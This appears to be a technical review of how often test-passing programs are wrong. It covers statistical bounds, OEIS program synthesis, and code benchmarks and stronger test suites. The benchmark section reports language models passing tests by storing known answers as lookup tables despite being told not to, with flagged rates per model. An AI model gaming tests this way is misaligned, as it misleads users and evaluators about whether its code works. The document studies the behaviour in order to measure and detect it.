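The shorter of two passing programs is not necessarily more likely to be correct. In the circle problem, the wrong formula, 2^(n−1), is much shorter than the right polynomial. The bound gives no guarantee in that case anyway, because the first five terms are neither random nor numerous enough. Length also depends on the programming language, and the right program would be the shorter one in a language with a built-in function for circle regions.

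Any other way of dividing the risk works equally well if the tester fixes it beforehand. For example, each program's share of the risk could be the probability that the model writes it. A program that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts then needs as many tests as one chosen from 1,000 candidates, which is about 99 for a bound of 10%. That is far fewer than it would need if its share depended on its length in characters, but the probability must come from a model that has not seen the tests, either in training or in the prompt.

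### A search that reacts to its tests

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposition-Based Synthesis for Applying Divide-and-Conquer-Like Algorithmic Paradigms*, divide the risk across rounds. Their system, AutoLifter, is a synthesizer, a program that searches for other programs, and it turns slow programs on lists into fast ones. For example, a fast program can find the second-smallest number in a list by splitting the list in two, solving each half and combining the results. The second-smallest number from each half is not enough to find the answer, so the program must also keep the smallest number from each half. AutoLifter has to discover both this extra value and the rule for combining the results.

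AutoLifter proposes a candidate and checks it. If the check finds an input on which the candidate fails, AutoLifter adds that input to the examples that the next candidate must fit. Each candidate therefore depends on earlier checks, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds the search will take.

AutoLifter deals with this by using more random inputs in each round, with 10,000 in the first, 20,000 in the second, 30,000 in the third and so on. A candidate that is wrong on more than 0.1% of inputs passes the first round with probability at most w = e^(−10), or about 0.0045%. The limit is w² in the second round and w³ in the third. Over all possible rounds, these limits add up to w/(1 − w), which is less than 4.55 × 10^(−5). So the chance that the search ends with a program that is wrong on more than 0.1% of inputs is under 1 in 20,000, however long it runs. If every round used 10,000 inputs,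 the total limit would keep growing and reach about 4.5% after 1,000 rounds.

The guarantee covers only the distribution that AutoLifter samples. By default, its lists have at most ten elements, each between −5 and 5, so a program that fails on lists of eleven could still have a failure probability of zero under that distribution. AutoLifter also runs a model checker, a tool that searches systematically for violations, but only on lists of up to six elements. Ji and colleagues therefore checked the results by hand. AutoLifter had solved 82 of 96 tasks, and all 82 solutions were completely correct. This result goes beyond the guarantee, probably because AutoLifter prefers short programs and builds them from a small set of standard operations, which leaves little room for an exception at length eleven.

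### Sampling only where proof has failed

Random testing is wasteful when errors can occur only in a small part of the input space. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes DiSE, a tool that first tries to prove how the program behaves on whole regions of inputs, then samples from the regions where the proof fails.

One example is a simplified safety monitor that takes a whole number x. If x is below 50, it always returns "safe". If x is 50 or more, it may go wrong, depending on a complicated condition. Small inputs are much more common than large ones, and only 0.57% of inputs are 50 or more, so a tester who samples from all inputs would draw one that large about once in 175 tries. A solver, which reasons about all the inputs that satisfy a formula at once, can't settle the condition.

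DiSE begins with a small random sample, nearly all of which falls below 50. The path those runs take through the code suggests that every input below 50 behaves the same way. One call to the solver proves this, which settles 99.43% of the probability without further sampling. For the rest, the solver returns "unknown". DiSE then compares the unsettled 0.57% with the precision the user requested for the failure probability. It can stop if that precision is 1%, but if it is 0.1%, it draws more inputs from the unsettled region only.

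The saving follows from the 3/n rule. If the unproved region has probability w and the program fails there with probability r, its overall failure probability is wr. This is at most τ if r is at most τ/w, which takes about 3w/τ runs without a failure inside the region to show, instead of 3/τ runs across all inputs. For the monitor and a target of 0.1%, that is about 17 runs instead of 3,000. For the one-in-a-billion target, proving the program correct on all but a thousandth of the input probability reduces the runs needed from three billion to three million, and proving it correct on all but a millionth reduces them to 3,000.

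DiSE needs somewhat more runs than this because its stopping point depends on the results. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If testers stop as soon as the interval looks good, it will fail to contain the true value more often than its stated confidence level allows. DiSE uses a wider interval that stays valid whenever the user stops.

Ray and Thakkar tried the tool on 126 small programs with loops from a software verification competition. They compared it with sampling alone and with symbolic reasoning alone.

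| Method | Programs with an exact result | Median half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Symbolic reasoning alone | 51 | 0.043 |
| DiSE | 59 | 0.0030 |

Sampling alone had the narrower interval in the median case, and it beat DiSE on 62 of the 126 programs. DiSE's advantages were its exact results and its efficiency on rare failures. The 126 programs were the ones out of an original 601 that suited the tool. Many of the others used features that it doesn't support, such as pointers, or ran for too long. The competition doesn't supply a distribution of use, so Ray and Thakkar assumed one in which small numbers are more common. Their guarantee holds only if that distribution is exactly right.

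### Estimates without expected outputs

All these methods need a way to recognise a wrong output. A fuzzer, which automatically generates large numbers of inputs, usually detects only crashes and similar faults. Böhme proposes a way to estimate the remaining risk when a long run of fuzzing has found nothing. The method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see.

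The tester classifies each input by what the program does with it, such as which branches of the code it runs, and counts each distinct behaviour as a species. If f₁ species have appeared exactly once in n inputs, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows a new species is f₁/n. When many species have appeared only once, there are probably more that haven't been seen yet. An input that exposes an error would also count as a new species, so Böhme uses f₁/n as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. With 10,000 inputs and 20 species seen exactly once, this bound is 0.2%.

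This is an estimate with no stated confidence. It is zero if every behaviour has appeared at least twice, whereas the 3/n rule never gives zero. It also covers only the fuzzer's inputs, which may not resemble those of users, and only the errors that the fuzzer can detect. For example, the function 2^(n−1) never crashes, so a fuzzer without a reference answer would report no error.

Another substitute for an oracle is a second program. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be right, at least one of the programs is wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2026) defines a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two programs it writes independently disagree on a random input. The model's error is the probability that one such program is wrong on a random input. Either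 program could be the wrong one, so the incoherence is at most twice the error. If the incoherence is 20%, the error is at least 10%.

The inequality gives no upper limit on the error. If 29 random draws, each of two programs and an input, show no disagreement, the usual formula bounds the incoherence by 10% at 95% confidence, but the error could still be 100%. For example, a model that always answers the circle problem with 2^(n−1) has zero incoherence, even though that formula is wrong.

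Valentin and colleagues tested the measure with 16 language models from 2025 and earlier on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. For each task they drew ten programs from a model and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. Of the tasks where comparison with the reference solution revealed errors, the programs disagreed with one another on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. These are shares of tasks, not of wrong programs, and a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. There were no false alarms, which the inequality guarantees when each input has only one right output. If a task has several acceptable answers, two correct programs could disagree.

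Agreement was a weaker signal. On the MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error was still 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval it was 5%, compared with 11%. The remaining errors are ones the model makes consistently. Engineers had the same problem when they tried to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Butler and Finelli argue that one cannot simply assume such versions fail independently, and programs from a single model have even more in common.

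More variety among the programs helped more than extra inputs did. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task detected 40% of the tasks with errors, ten detected 72% and fifty detected 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes the model's choices more random, increased detection from 54% to 81%. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 increased it only from 68% to 74%, since programs that share a mistake give the same output on every input.

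## Programs fitted to known integer sequences

These formulas give no guarantee for a program that has matched the first terms of a sequence, because those terms are not a random sample. The error rate of such programs has to be measured instead, and the OEIS makes this possible. Each entry lists the first terms of a sequence, usually fewer than 100. Many entries also link to a longer table, called a b-file, which may run to 10,000 terms. If a search accepts programs for matching only the listed terms, the rest of the b-file can serve as held-out tests.

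### Searching with nothing but the terms

Gauthier and Urban (2022), in *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch*, built a system that receives the terms of a sequence without its definition, and that has no human-written programs to learn from. It writes in a small language made for the purpose, with the constants 0, 1 and 2, two variables, basic arithmetic, a conditional and three kinds of loop. Each round has three steps:

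1. **Search.** The system picks 160 sequences at random and spends ten minutes building programs for each. In the first round it assembles them at random. Later, a neural network takes the target terms and the unfinished program as input and suggests what to add.
2. **Check.** The system runs each finished program on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and compares the outputs with the whole OEIS. It accepts the program for any sequence whose listed terms it reproduces in full within the time limit, even if the search was aiming at another sequence. If several programs match, it keeps the shortest.
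3. **Learn.** The network trains on the accepted programs, and the next round begins.

Random assembly solved 993 sequences, and 25 more rounds brought the total to 27,987. Of the accepted programs, 12,639 could be compared with 100 further terms from a b-file, and more than 92% of those matched all 100.

Entries with very few terms are the riskiest. The one for a simplified Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, has only four terms: 1, 3, 7 and 61. The system's program reproduces them by starting with u = 1 and repeatedly replacing u with 2F(u+2) − u, where F(k) is the k-th Fibonacci number. Its fifth term is 13,114,940,639,623, but the correct value is 2^(2^(2^(2^16))) − 3, which is too large to write out in full.

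A time limit can also favour a wrong program over a right one. The system found a correct test for primes based on factorials, but a program that used it to list the primes ran too slowly to be accepted. In an earlier run, the system had found a faster method, which keeps each n that divides 2^n − 2. Every prime has this property, but so does 341, which is 11 × 31. The resulting list matches the primes for 68 terms, then has 341 where 347 should be.

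### The smallest program and the fastest

*Alien Coding* (Gauthier, Olšák and Urban, 2023) replaced the network with a language-translation model that takes a sequence's terms as input and outputs a program. In each round, the model proposed 240 programs for each of 351,663 sequences, or 84 million candidates. The checker compared every candidate with every sequence, so there were many chances for accidental matches. This time the system kept two programs per sequence, the smallest and the fastest.

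After 190 rounds it had solved 78,118 sequences, of which 40,577 had 100 further terms in a b-file.

| | Smallest programs | Fastest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Checked on 100 further terms | 40,577 | 40,577 |
| Timed out | 14,701 | 11,056 |
| Finished | 25,876 | 29,521 |
| Matched, of those that finished | 90.57% | 77.51% |
| Did not match (approximate number) | 2,440 | 6,640 |

Among the programs that finished, the false discovery rate was therefore at least 9.4% for the smallest and 22.5% for the fastest, provided the b-files are right. When the programs that timed out are included, the share that were wrong ranges from 6% to 42% for the smallest and from 16% to 44% for the fastest. The low figures assume that every program that timed out was correct, and the high figures assume that every one was wrong. A timeout is weak evidence of whether a program is correct. The checker also stops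 a program that produces a number of about 309 digits or more, which a correct program for a fast-growing sequence may well do.

The two columns don't cover the same sequences, either. At least 3,645 sequences count towards the fast figure but not the small one, and they may be harder than the rest. Still, there is good reason to expect more errors among the fastest programs. Removing steps makes a program faster, and the checker will accept the result if the listed terms don't depend on those steps, even if later terms do.

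Gauthier and colleagues found loops in the generated programs that stop too early for some inputs. One OEIS sequence gives what is left of x after subtracting 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, until the next number is larger than the remainder. The number of subtractions grows roughly like the square root of 2x. The programs' language has no square root, and the number of repetitions must be set before a loop starts, so the programs used linear estimates such as 2 + x/5, rounded down. Extra repetitions do not change the result. In later rounds, as speed mattered more, the estimates grew more slowly with x, dividing it by numbers above 50. The system invented more than 80 of these bounds, and some are too low for certain values of x.

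One bound of this form is 10 + x/50, rounded down. It allows enough subtractions up to x = 77 but too few from 78 to 3,799. The program is correct for every x from 3,850 onwards, because a straight line eventually overtakes a square root.

Another common error was relying on an approximation to a real number such as π. For example, a program that computes the whole part of nπ using 355/113 for π gets the first 112 terms right. At n = 113 it returns 355 instead of 354, and up to about n = 33,000 it fails only at multiples of 113.

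### A wider check of the first run

Moreira and Stubbs (2026), in *Sequencelib*, translated the 27,987 programs of the 2022 run into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and ran each one on every term in its sequence's main entry. Where a b-file existed, they also sampled 100 of its terms uniformly. They dropped 2,462 programs (8.8%) because at least one value disagreed. Only three programs timed out.

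That is close to the earlier figure, but it mixes different causes. All these programs had matched the main entry in 2022, so a disagreement there would suggest an error in the translation or a later edit to the entry. A disagreement with the b-file more likely means that the program was always wrong. Moreira and Stubbs count the two together, which could make the share of wrong programs look too high. But programs for sequences without a b-file received no new test, so wrong ones would have gone undetected.

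The project proved more than 1.6 million theorems about the programs that survived. Each gives the value of one program at one input. The theorems are therefore test cases with very reliable results, and they don't establish that a program is right for every n.

### Models that are given the definition

Most people who ask a language model for code describe what they want, so a wrong program can result without matching the known terms by chance. O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks*, gave models the name and comments of an OEIS sequence and asked for a Python program that prints the n-th term. The benchmark has 1,000 sequences, half labelled "easy" in the OEIS and half labelled "hard". Half of each group were recent additions, chosen so that the models would not have seen them in training.

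The tests were listed terms of each sequence, so a program could pass by storing them. O'Malley and colleagues forbade this in the prompt and warned that such a program would fail. To enforce the rule, they had another model, GPT-4o, read each program and flag lookup tables, and they gave flagged programs a score of zero. At first, GPT-4o's verdicts matched a human judge's on 86% of programs. After they added six judged examples to its prompt, agreement rose to 95% on a fresh set.

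| Model | Flagged, recent easy sequences | Flagged, recent hard sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8% | 37.6% |
| o3 | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |

The last two models both date from the second half of 2025, and the difference between them suggests that storing answers varies by model and that greater ability alone doesn't prevent it. Small differences in the table mean little, because each column covers only 250 sequences. A rate of 2.4% is six programs, and a detector that disagrees with a person 5% of the time would misjudge about twelve. The rates cover all the programs a model wrote, including those that would have failed anyway, so they are not false discovery rates.

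Testing programs on later terms would catch most lookup tables, but for some hard sequences nobody knows any later terms. The benchmark includes Ramsey numbers, where finding a single new value can take a massive computer search. A table of the known values may be the only useful program anyone could write, which is one reason people can disagree about what counts as cheating.

People can also miss errors when they read the code. One sequence consists of the primes p for which a square and a different cube both lie between p and the next prime. The first term is 7, because 8 is a cube, 9 is a square, and the next prime is 11. O'Malley and colleagues present a program by Llama 405B as correct but too slow. But the program looks for a cube only after it has found a square, so it misses 7 and gives 23 as the first term, an error that a test on that term exposes. The program by o3, which had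 a perfect score, gives 7.

*UTMath* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests programs on late terms of a sequence as well as the usual opening ones. The benchmark has 1,053 problems from the OEIS. For each problem, the researchers ran the Mathematica program in the OEIS entry to find the last term it could reach in ten seconds, up to the millionth, and used the final ten terms as extra tests. GPT-4o solved 34.95% of the problems when tested on the opening terms alone and 26.93% when the late terms were included. For each of eight models, between 17% and 27% of the programs that passed on the opening terms failed on the late ones.

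The late terms proved at most 17% to 27% of the passing programs wrong, and the share could be much lower. These terms were chosen to separate fast programs from slow ones, and the published scores combine correct programs that run out of time with programs that return the wrong number, so the failure rate can't be read as a false discovery rate. Recording whether each failure was a wrong number or no number would separate the two. The expected values come from the Mathematica programs, so an error in one of those would also make correct programs fail. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do quite differently.

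### Which terms to test

Late terms are also weak tests when a sequence becomes simpler as it goes on. Gerald H (2017), in *OEIS A212558*, asked readers of a calculator forum to prove that a sequence based on digit sums is 0 for every n above 2,999. This is true because the formula subtracts one remainder from another, and the two are equal for all such n. A program that always returns 0 would pass every test in that range but fail one of the earliest tests.

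The table below compares four ways of choosing terms, using wrong programs of the kinds described so far. The last row is a yes-or-no question about the OEIS sequence A303639, explained below.

| Wrong program | First 60 terms | Next 100 terms | 100 random terms from the first 10,000 | Last 10 of the first 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists primes using 2^n − 2 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
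| Subtracts with the loop bound 10 + x/50 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Uses 355/113 for π | Passes | Fails | Passes 41% of the time | Passes |
| Returns 0 for A212558 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Answers "yes" for every n above 1 in A303639 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The next 100 terms do well here partly because these errors begin soon after the opening terms. They would have missed an error that first appeared at n = 500, and random terms would have been better. Random terms often miss sparse errors, such as those at multiples of 113. Mixing early terms with random ones from the rest of the table covers most of the cases above. Adding the late terms helps only where errors persist or where speed matters.

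How the task is posed also affects how easily tests detect an error. In the list of primes, the extra entry 341 shifts every later term, so testing any term from the 69th onwards reveals the mistake. If the task were to say whether a given n is prime, the same method would be wrong only at 341 and other rare composites, and most tests would miss it.

Two different sequences in the OEIS can agree for many terms. In *Coincidences*, Fischer used a program to search the OEIS for pairs in which the terms of one sequence begin the other. One pair consists of the primes that divide some number of the form 3^k + 1, and the primes p for which no whole number x gives x^8 a remainder of 3 when divided by p. Apart from 2, which is only in the first sequence, the two agree on every prime below 769. They differ at 769, which divides 3^24 + 1 but also has an x for which x^8 leaves remainder 3. Another OEIS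 sequence, contributed by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, first differs from an older one at n = 145.

Sun's A303639 stayed with a simple pattern for much longer. OEIS's *A303639* (2018) counts the ways to write n as

a² + b² + C(2c+1, c) + C(2d+1, d),

where a, b, c and d are whole numbers from 0 upwards, a is at most b, and c is at most d. Sun conjectured that there is at least one way for every n above 1. The entry lists 80 terms, its b-file has 10,000, and a computer search had confirmed the conjecture up to 600 million.

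The conjecture is false. In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026) asked language models to prove or disprove 492 open conjectures from the OEIS in Lean, and one model showed, in a run that cost about $7, that 800,322,180 can't be written this way. Since C(33, 16) is larger than this number, c and d can be at most 15, which leaves 136 pairs to try. For each pair, subtracting the two binomial coefficients leaves a number with a prime factor that has remainder 3 when divided by 4 and occurs an odd number of times. By a classical theorem, no such number is a sum of two squares.

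The proof doesn't show that 800,322,180 is the smallest exception. The OEIS entry lists no smaller one, and the earlier search rules out any up to 600 million. A program that always answered "yes" for n above 1 would have passed every test anyone had run. Sun made a similar conjecture with C(2c, c) and C(2d, d) as the last two terms, and OEIS reports that a search up to 100 billion has found no exception.

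Other conjectures in Adamczewski's results failed even later. In one sequence, each term depends on the greatest common divisor of the two terms before it. From n = 3,775 onwards that divisor seemed always to be 1, which would let a program skip calculating it and just add the two terms and 1. This shortcut first fails at or before n = 249,580,077,008. These cases show that very late failures occur in natural problems, but not how common such failures are, because a conjecture with an early counterexample would not have stayed open long enough to get into the benchmark.

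### From sequences to ordinary code

The error rates of 9.4% and 22.5% come from programs in Gauthier and Urban's unusual language, where even a moderately large number takes many symbols to write. Their system's first program for x⁴ + 324 had 654 symbols because it built up 324 by adding 1 over and over. A program that stored dozens of terms would be very long, so a search that prefers short programs is unlikely to find it. In Python, a table of 60 numbers takes a few lines, and an exception for a single input takes one. Ordinary code can therefore overfit in ways that these experiments could hardly have produced.

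Another difference could have the opposite effect. A search given only the terms cannot distinguish the intended sequence from others that start the same way, but a model given the definition can get it right even when the terms are ambiguous, as they are for the circle problem. A smaller share of the model's passing programs could therefore be wrong, even if its tests are no better.

The inputs also differ. A sequence takes a single whole number, so its inputs have a natural order for testing. A function that edits text or updates a customer's account has no obvious next 100 inputs, and its mistakes may depend on combinations that no ordering would bring together. The sequences with long b-files are also a selected group, since somebody had to be able to compute all those terms.

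A b-file is finite too, so a program that matches all of it may still be wrong at the next term. Gauthier and Urban ruled that out for a few programs, including the one that recognises primes with factorials, by proving that the formula is right for every n.

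## Grading the same programs again with stronger tests

Researchers could use the tables of known terms as held-out tests for sequence programs, but most programming tasks have no ready-made tests like these. To find out how many passing programs are wrong, researchers have to make new tests and run the same programs on them. If the new tests are right, a program that passed the old suite but fails the new one is a false positive of the old suite.

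### HumanEval with eighty times as many tests

The best-known experiment of this kind dates from 2023. Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus and used it to raise the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6 to 764.1. (The 9.6 includes four problems that compare the program with a reference on about 100 random inputs. Without those, the average is 7.3.)

EvalPlus needs a reference program for each problem. It shows ChatGPT the reference and a few existing inputs and asks for more difficult ones, which gives about 30 seed inputs. ChatGPT was too slow and costly to write thousands more, so EvalPlus generates the rest by mutation. It picks an input from the pool, makes a small change that depends on the data type, and adds the result to the pool. A whole number goes up or down by 1, a list loses, gains or repeats an item, and a string loses or repeats a piece. Within a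 one-hour computing time limit, this produced 1,000 more inputs for a typical problem.

Some mutated inputs break the rules of the problem, for example by giving a negative length. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote contracts (conditions an input must meet, such as n > 0) for 83 of the 164 problems. EvalPlus discards inputs that violate the contract and runs the reference solution on the others to get the expected outputs.

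The new inputs exposed the error in ChatGPT's common-elements function, which turned its sorted result into a set. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8. Standard Python places a small whole number in a small set according to its remainder after division by 8, and 8 comes out first because its remainder is 0. Three of HumanEval's own inputs have an 8 in the first list, but none has an 8 in the second, so 8 is never in the result.

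GPT-4 wrote one program for each of the 164 problems. Of these, 145 passed the original tests and 125 passed the extended ones, so at least 20 of the 145 (14%) were wrong. The extended tests also reversed the order of two other models. ChatGPT scored 73.2% on the original tests, ahead of a version of CodeLlama tuned by the company Phind, at 71.3%. On the extended tests, the CodeLlama version led 67.1% to 63.4%.

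Across the 26 models, the largest proportional drop was 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. Wrong passes matter more at large k only for weak models. For StableLM, one of the weakest, the drop grew from 4% at pass@1 to 25% at pass@100, while for the untuned CodeLlama-34B it shrank from 17% to 6%. The drop shrinks for a fairly good model because pass@100 counts a problem as solved if one program in a hundred is correct, and such a model usually writes at least one.

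### Fifty programs read by hand

A year earlier, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* had checked passing programs by hand. From each dataset, it used 50 problems that a small version of its model had apparently solved. The figures below are false discovery rates.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
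| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The 4% is two programs out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. The rows also differ in how many attempts the model had per problem, with 200 on HumanEval, 10,000 on APPS and a million on CodeContests. More attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass, which makes the 4% more impressive. But the team also removed problems with too few tests, so the added tests don't explain the whole fall from 62%.

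The last column shows that even with the added tests, 42% of the passing programs gave right answers but would have run out of time in a contest. Codeforces, the contest site that supplied the problems, doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so the team had mostly short inputs to mutate. Changing a digit or swapping two characters doesn't make a short input long enough to expose a slow program. Whether a slow program is wrong depends on the specification, which in contests includes a time limit.

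### Scores of newer models

The models in those two experiments are long out of date. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 2025 models on contest problems, before and after adding tests designed to break particular wrong programs.

| Model | Original tests | With added tests | Passing programs that then failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 2.0% |
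| GPT-5-Mini | 78.4% | 76.7% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 61.9% | 59.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 51.0% | 47.5% | 6.9% |

These drops are much smaller than those in 2023, partly because the original tests here were already much better than HumanEval's. The share of passes that are wrong rises as the models get weaker, as expected from the formula for the false discovery rate. Shi and colleagues point out that GPT-5-Mini overtakes Gemini on the stronger tests, but the lead is only 0.2 points on each set of tests, which is too small to mean much.

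### Suites measured on programs already judged

Researchers cannot learn how many correct programs a suite rejects by rerunning only the programs that passed it, and they have to rely on the larger suite to decide which programs are correct. Verdicts from contest sites are a better standard, because the sites have judged millions of submissions with official tests, many of them private. Researchers can run their own suite on the same submissions and compare the verdicts. The true-positive rate is the share of correct programs that the suite passes, and the true-negative rate is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong programs that it passes, or one minus the true-negative rate.

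Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *CodeContests+* to compare AlphaCode's tests with their own new suite. They took 10,166 problems with at least ten correct and ten wrong submissions, sampled up to 100 of each kind per problem, and ran all 1.72 million programs. On more than 4,000 of the problems, AlphaCode's suite rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs but also at least 90% of the correct ones, so its true-negative rate there was high only because it rejected nearly everything.

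Wang and colleagues found two main causes. About a third of the generated inputs in CodeContests broke the rules of their problem. The dataset also had no way to accept more than one right answer. For example, a problem may require listing tasks so that each comes after the tasks it depends on. Many orders are often valid, but a harness that compares the output with one stored order fails all the others.

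With the new tests, almost twice as many problems had both rates at 90% or more. The number of tests was not the reason, because a version with 25 tests per problem still had over 80% more such problems than CodeContests, which has 101 tests per problem.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, measured what share of the programs that pass a test suite are wrong. They had three language models write ten programs each for 1,253 problems, and got official verdicts by submitting the programs to Codeforces or running the official tests of another site, AtCoder. They also used human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. The table gives this share, called the false discovery rate, for their own suite, HardTests, for CodeContests, and for TACO, a dataset whose test inputs a language model wrote directly.

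| Author of the programs | Difficulty | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Lowest | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Highest | 82% | 89% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | Lowest | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | Highest | 37% | 42% | 18% |
| People | Lowest | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| People | Highest | 38% | 43% | 36% |

All three suites do well on the easiest problems, because most of the programs are correct. On the hardest problems, more than four in five of the 7B model's programs that pass TACO's tests are wrong.

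HardTests is clearly better than TACO at catching wrong programs written by models, but not those written by people. Averaged over the difficulty levels, 21% of the human programs that passed HardTests were wrong, compared with 19% for TACO. He and colleagues attribute the difference between model and human programs to slow programs, which large inputs catch. Among the wrong programs, 30.0% of those written by models ran out of time, compared with 14.9% of those written by people. For human programs, the main benefit of HardTests is that it accepts 93% of the correct ones, while TACO accepts 81%.

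### How to build a test that breaks a program

Mutation changes an existing input without regard to the mistakes a programmer might make. The newer suites are designed to catch those mistakes, and most of them have a language model write a program that generates the inputs. A short program can generate a graph with a million nodes, which a model can't reliably print itself.

In Wang and colleagues' system, one model writes this generator. It reads the problem, lists the constraints on the input, identifies mistakes contestants are likely to make, and writes the generator with settings for properties such as input size and shape. It also supplies about 20 commands that run the generator with different settings. Each command can produce any number of inputs with different random seeds.

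Another model writes a validator, which checks each input against the constraints and reports any violation. The system sends these reports back to the first model, which corrects the generator. It tests the validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which must all be valid. That catches a validator that is too strict, but not one that has overlooked a constraint. (People make such mistakes too. Wang and colleagues mention an invalid test in the 2007 world finals of a major programming contest.)

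The expected output comes from a program that is known to be correct. If there isn't one, a model can write a brute-force program, which tries every possibility. This program is much easier to get right but slow, so the tester can compare the candidate with it on small inputs. For problems with several right answers, the tester needs a checker, a program that reads the input and output and determines whether the answer is acceptable.

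A large test input often isn't enough to expose a slow program. In an example from He and colleagues, the task is to add up the distances from all the nodes of a tree to its root, where each connection has a length. A naive program walks from each node to the root separately. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, a typical node is about a dozen steps from the root, so the program takes about a million steps in all. If the tree is a single chain, the same program takes about five billion. A generator that makes only random trees will almost never produce such a chain.

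HardTests therefore includes "hacking inputs". A model describes several flawed ways to solve the problem, identifies situations in which each would fail, and writes a generator for each situation. He and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of input on the grading of programs by the 7B model. At the second difficulty level, small inputs written directly by a model gave a false discovery rate of 56% when used alone. Adding inputs from ordinary generators lowered it to 47%, and adding hacking inputs lowered it to 5%. At the highest level, the ordinary generators accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the rate from 92% to 52%, and the hacking inputs lowered it to 44%.

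All these tests target mistakes that somebody might make. In Codeforces contests, participants can also "hack" a particular rival's program by submitting an input that makes it fail. Max Hort and Leon Moonen collected past hacks in a dataset called Codehacks (2025). Shi and colleagues explain that the programs originally hacked were not available through the site's public interface, so the dataset pairs hacks with other programs that fail on them.

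CodeHacker automatically searches for inputs that make a target program fail. It first tests its own validator and checker. The validator gets illegal inputs that look legal and legal inputs that look odd, and the checker gets wrong answers in the right format and right answers in an unusual form. CodeHacker repairs whatever fails, and people had to step in for fewer than 5% of problems. It then reads the target program, runs it on small inputs to confirm a suspected weakness, and calculates things like whether a number will overflow. It uses what it finds to write a generator for an input that exploits the weakness. The attack succeeds if the input is valid, the reference solution handles it correctly and the target fails.

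One of its attacks targets programs that compare strings by their hashes, which are numbers computed from the strings. Two different strings can have the same hash, and the program will then treat them as equal. If there are M possible hashes, about √M random strings give the attacker a good chance of finding such a pair. For a billion possible hashes, that is tens of thousands of strings. Only about 0.4% of submissions used this kind of hashing, but the attack broke all of them. Ordinary random tests would be very unlikely to do so.

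### What the attacks added

Shi and colleagues compared five suites on C++ submissions to 2,000 problems, half of which needed a custom checker. To be fair to the older suites, they first removed invalid inputs and used their own repaired checkers for all five. CodeContests++ is CodeContests+ with the successful attacks added.

| Suite | Valid inputs before removal | True-positive rate, ordinary problems | True-negative rate, ordinary problems | True-positive rate, custom checker | True-negative rate, custom checker |
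|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 99.0% | 76.3% | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| HardTests | 97.3% | 98.3% | 79.3% | 86.6% | 75.4% |
| TACO | 81.8% | 96.5% | 83.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 96.0% | 85.7% | 96.6% | 84.0% |
| CodeContests++ | 100% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 96.1% |

Without invalid inputs, the original CodeContests suite passes 99% of correct programs on ordinary problems, which supports Wang and colleagues' explanation of why it had rejected so many. Removing invalid inputs can also make a suite look slightly worse. On problems with custom checkers, it lowered the true-negative rate of CodeContests+ from 82.2% to 82.1%, because some wrong programs had been failing only on those inputs.

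On ordinary problems, CodeContests+ accepts 14.3% of wrong programs and CodeContests++ accepts 3.7%. For a model that gets 80% of its programs right, switching to CodeContests++ would lower the false discovery rate, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, from 3.6% to 1.0%. For a model that gets 20% right, the rate would fall from 37% to 13%.

However, the 96% figure is probably too high for new programs. The attacks were designed to break submissions from the same dataset, including ones that CodeContests+ had wrongly accepted, so it is unsurprising that the added tests catch them. The lower scores of the 2025 models are better evidence because the attacks were not designed against those models' programs.

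The attacker also failed often, although every program it targeted was wrong. It broke 65% of its targets with DeepSeek V3.2, 51% with GPT-5-Mini, and only 24% with DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. If a wrong program survives the best of these attacks 35% of the time, surviving one multiplies the odds that a program is correct by less than three.

### Which wrong programs to count

A true-negative rate depends on the wrong programs in the sample as well as on the tests. If thousands of contestants forget the same case, one test that covers it will reject all their programs and push the rate close to 100%, even though programs with rarer mistakes still pass.

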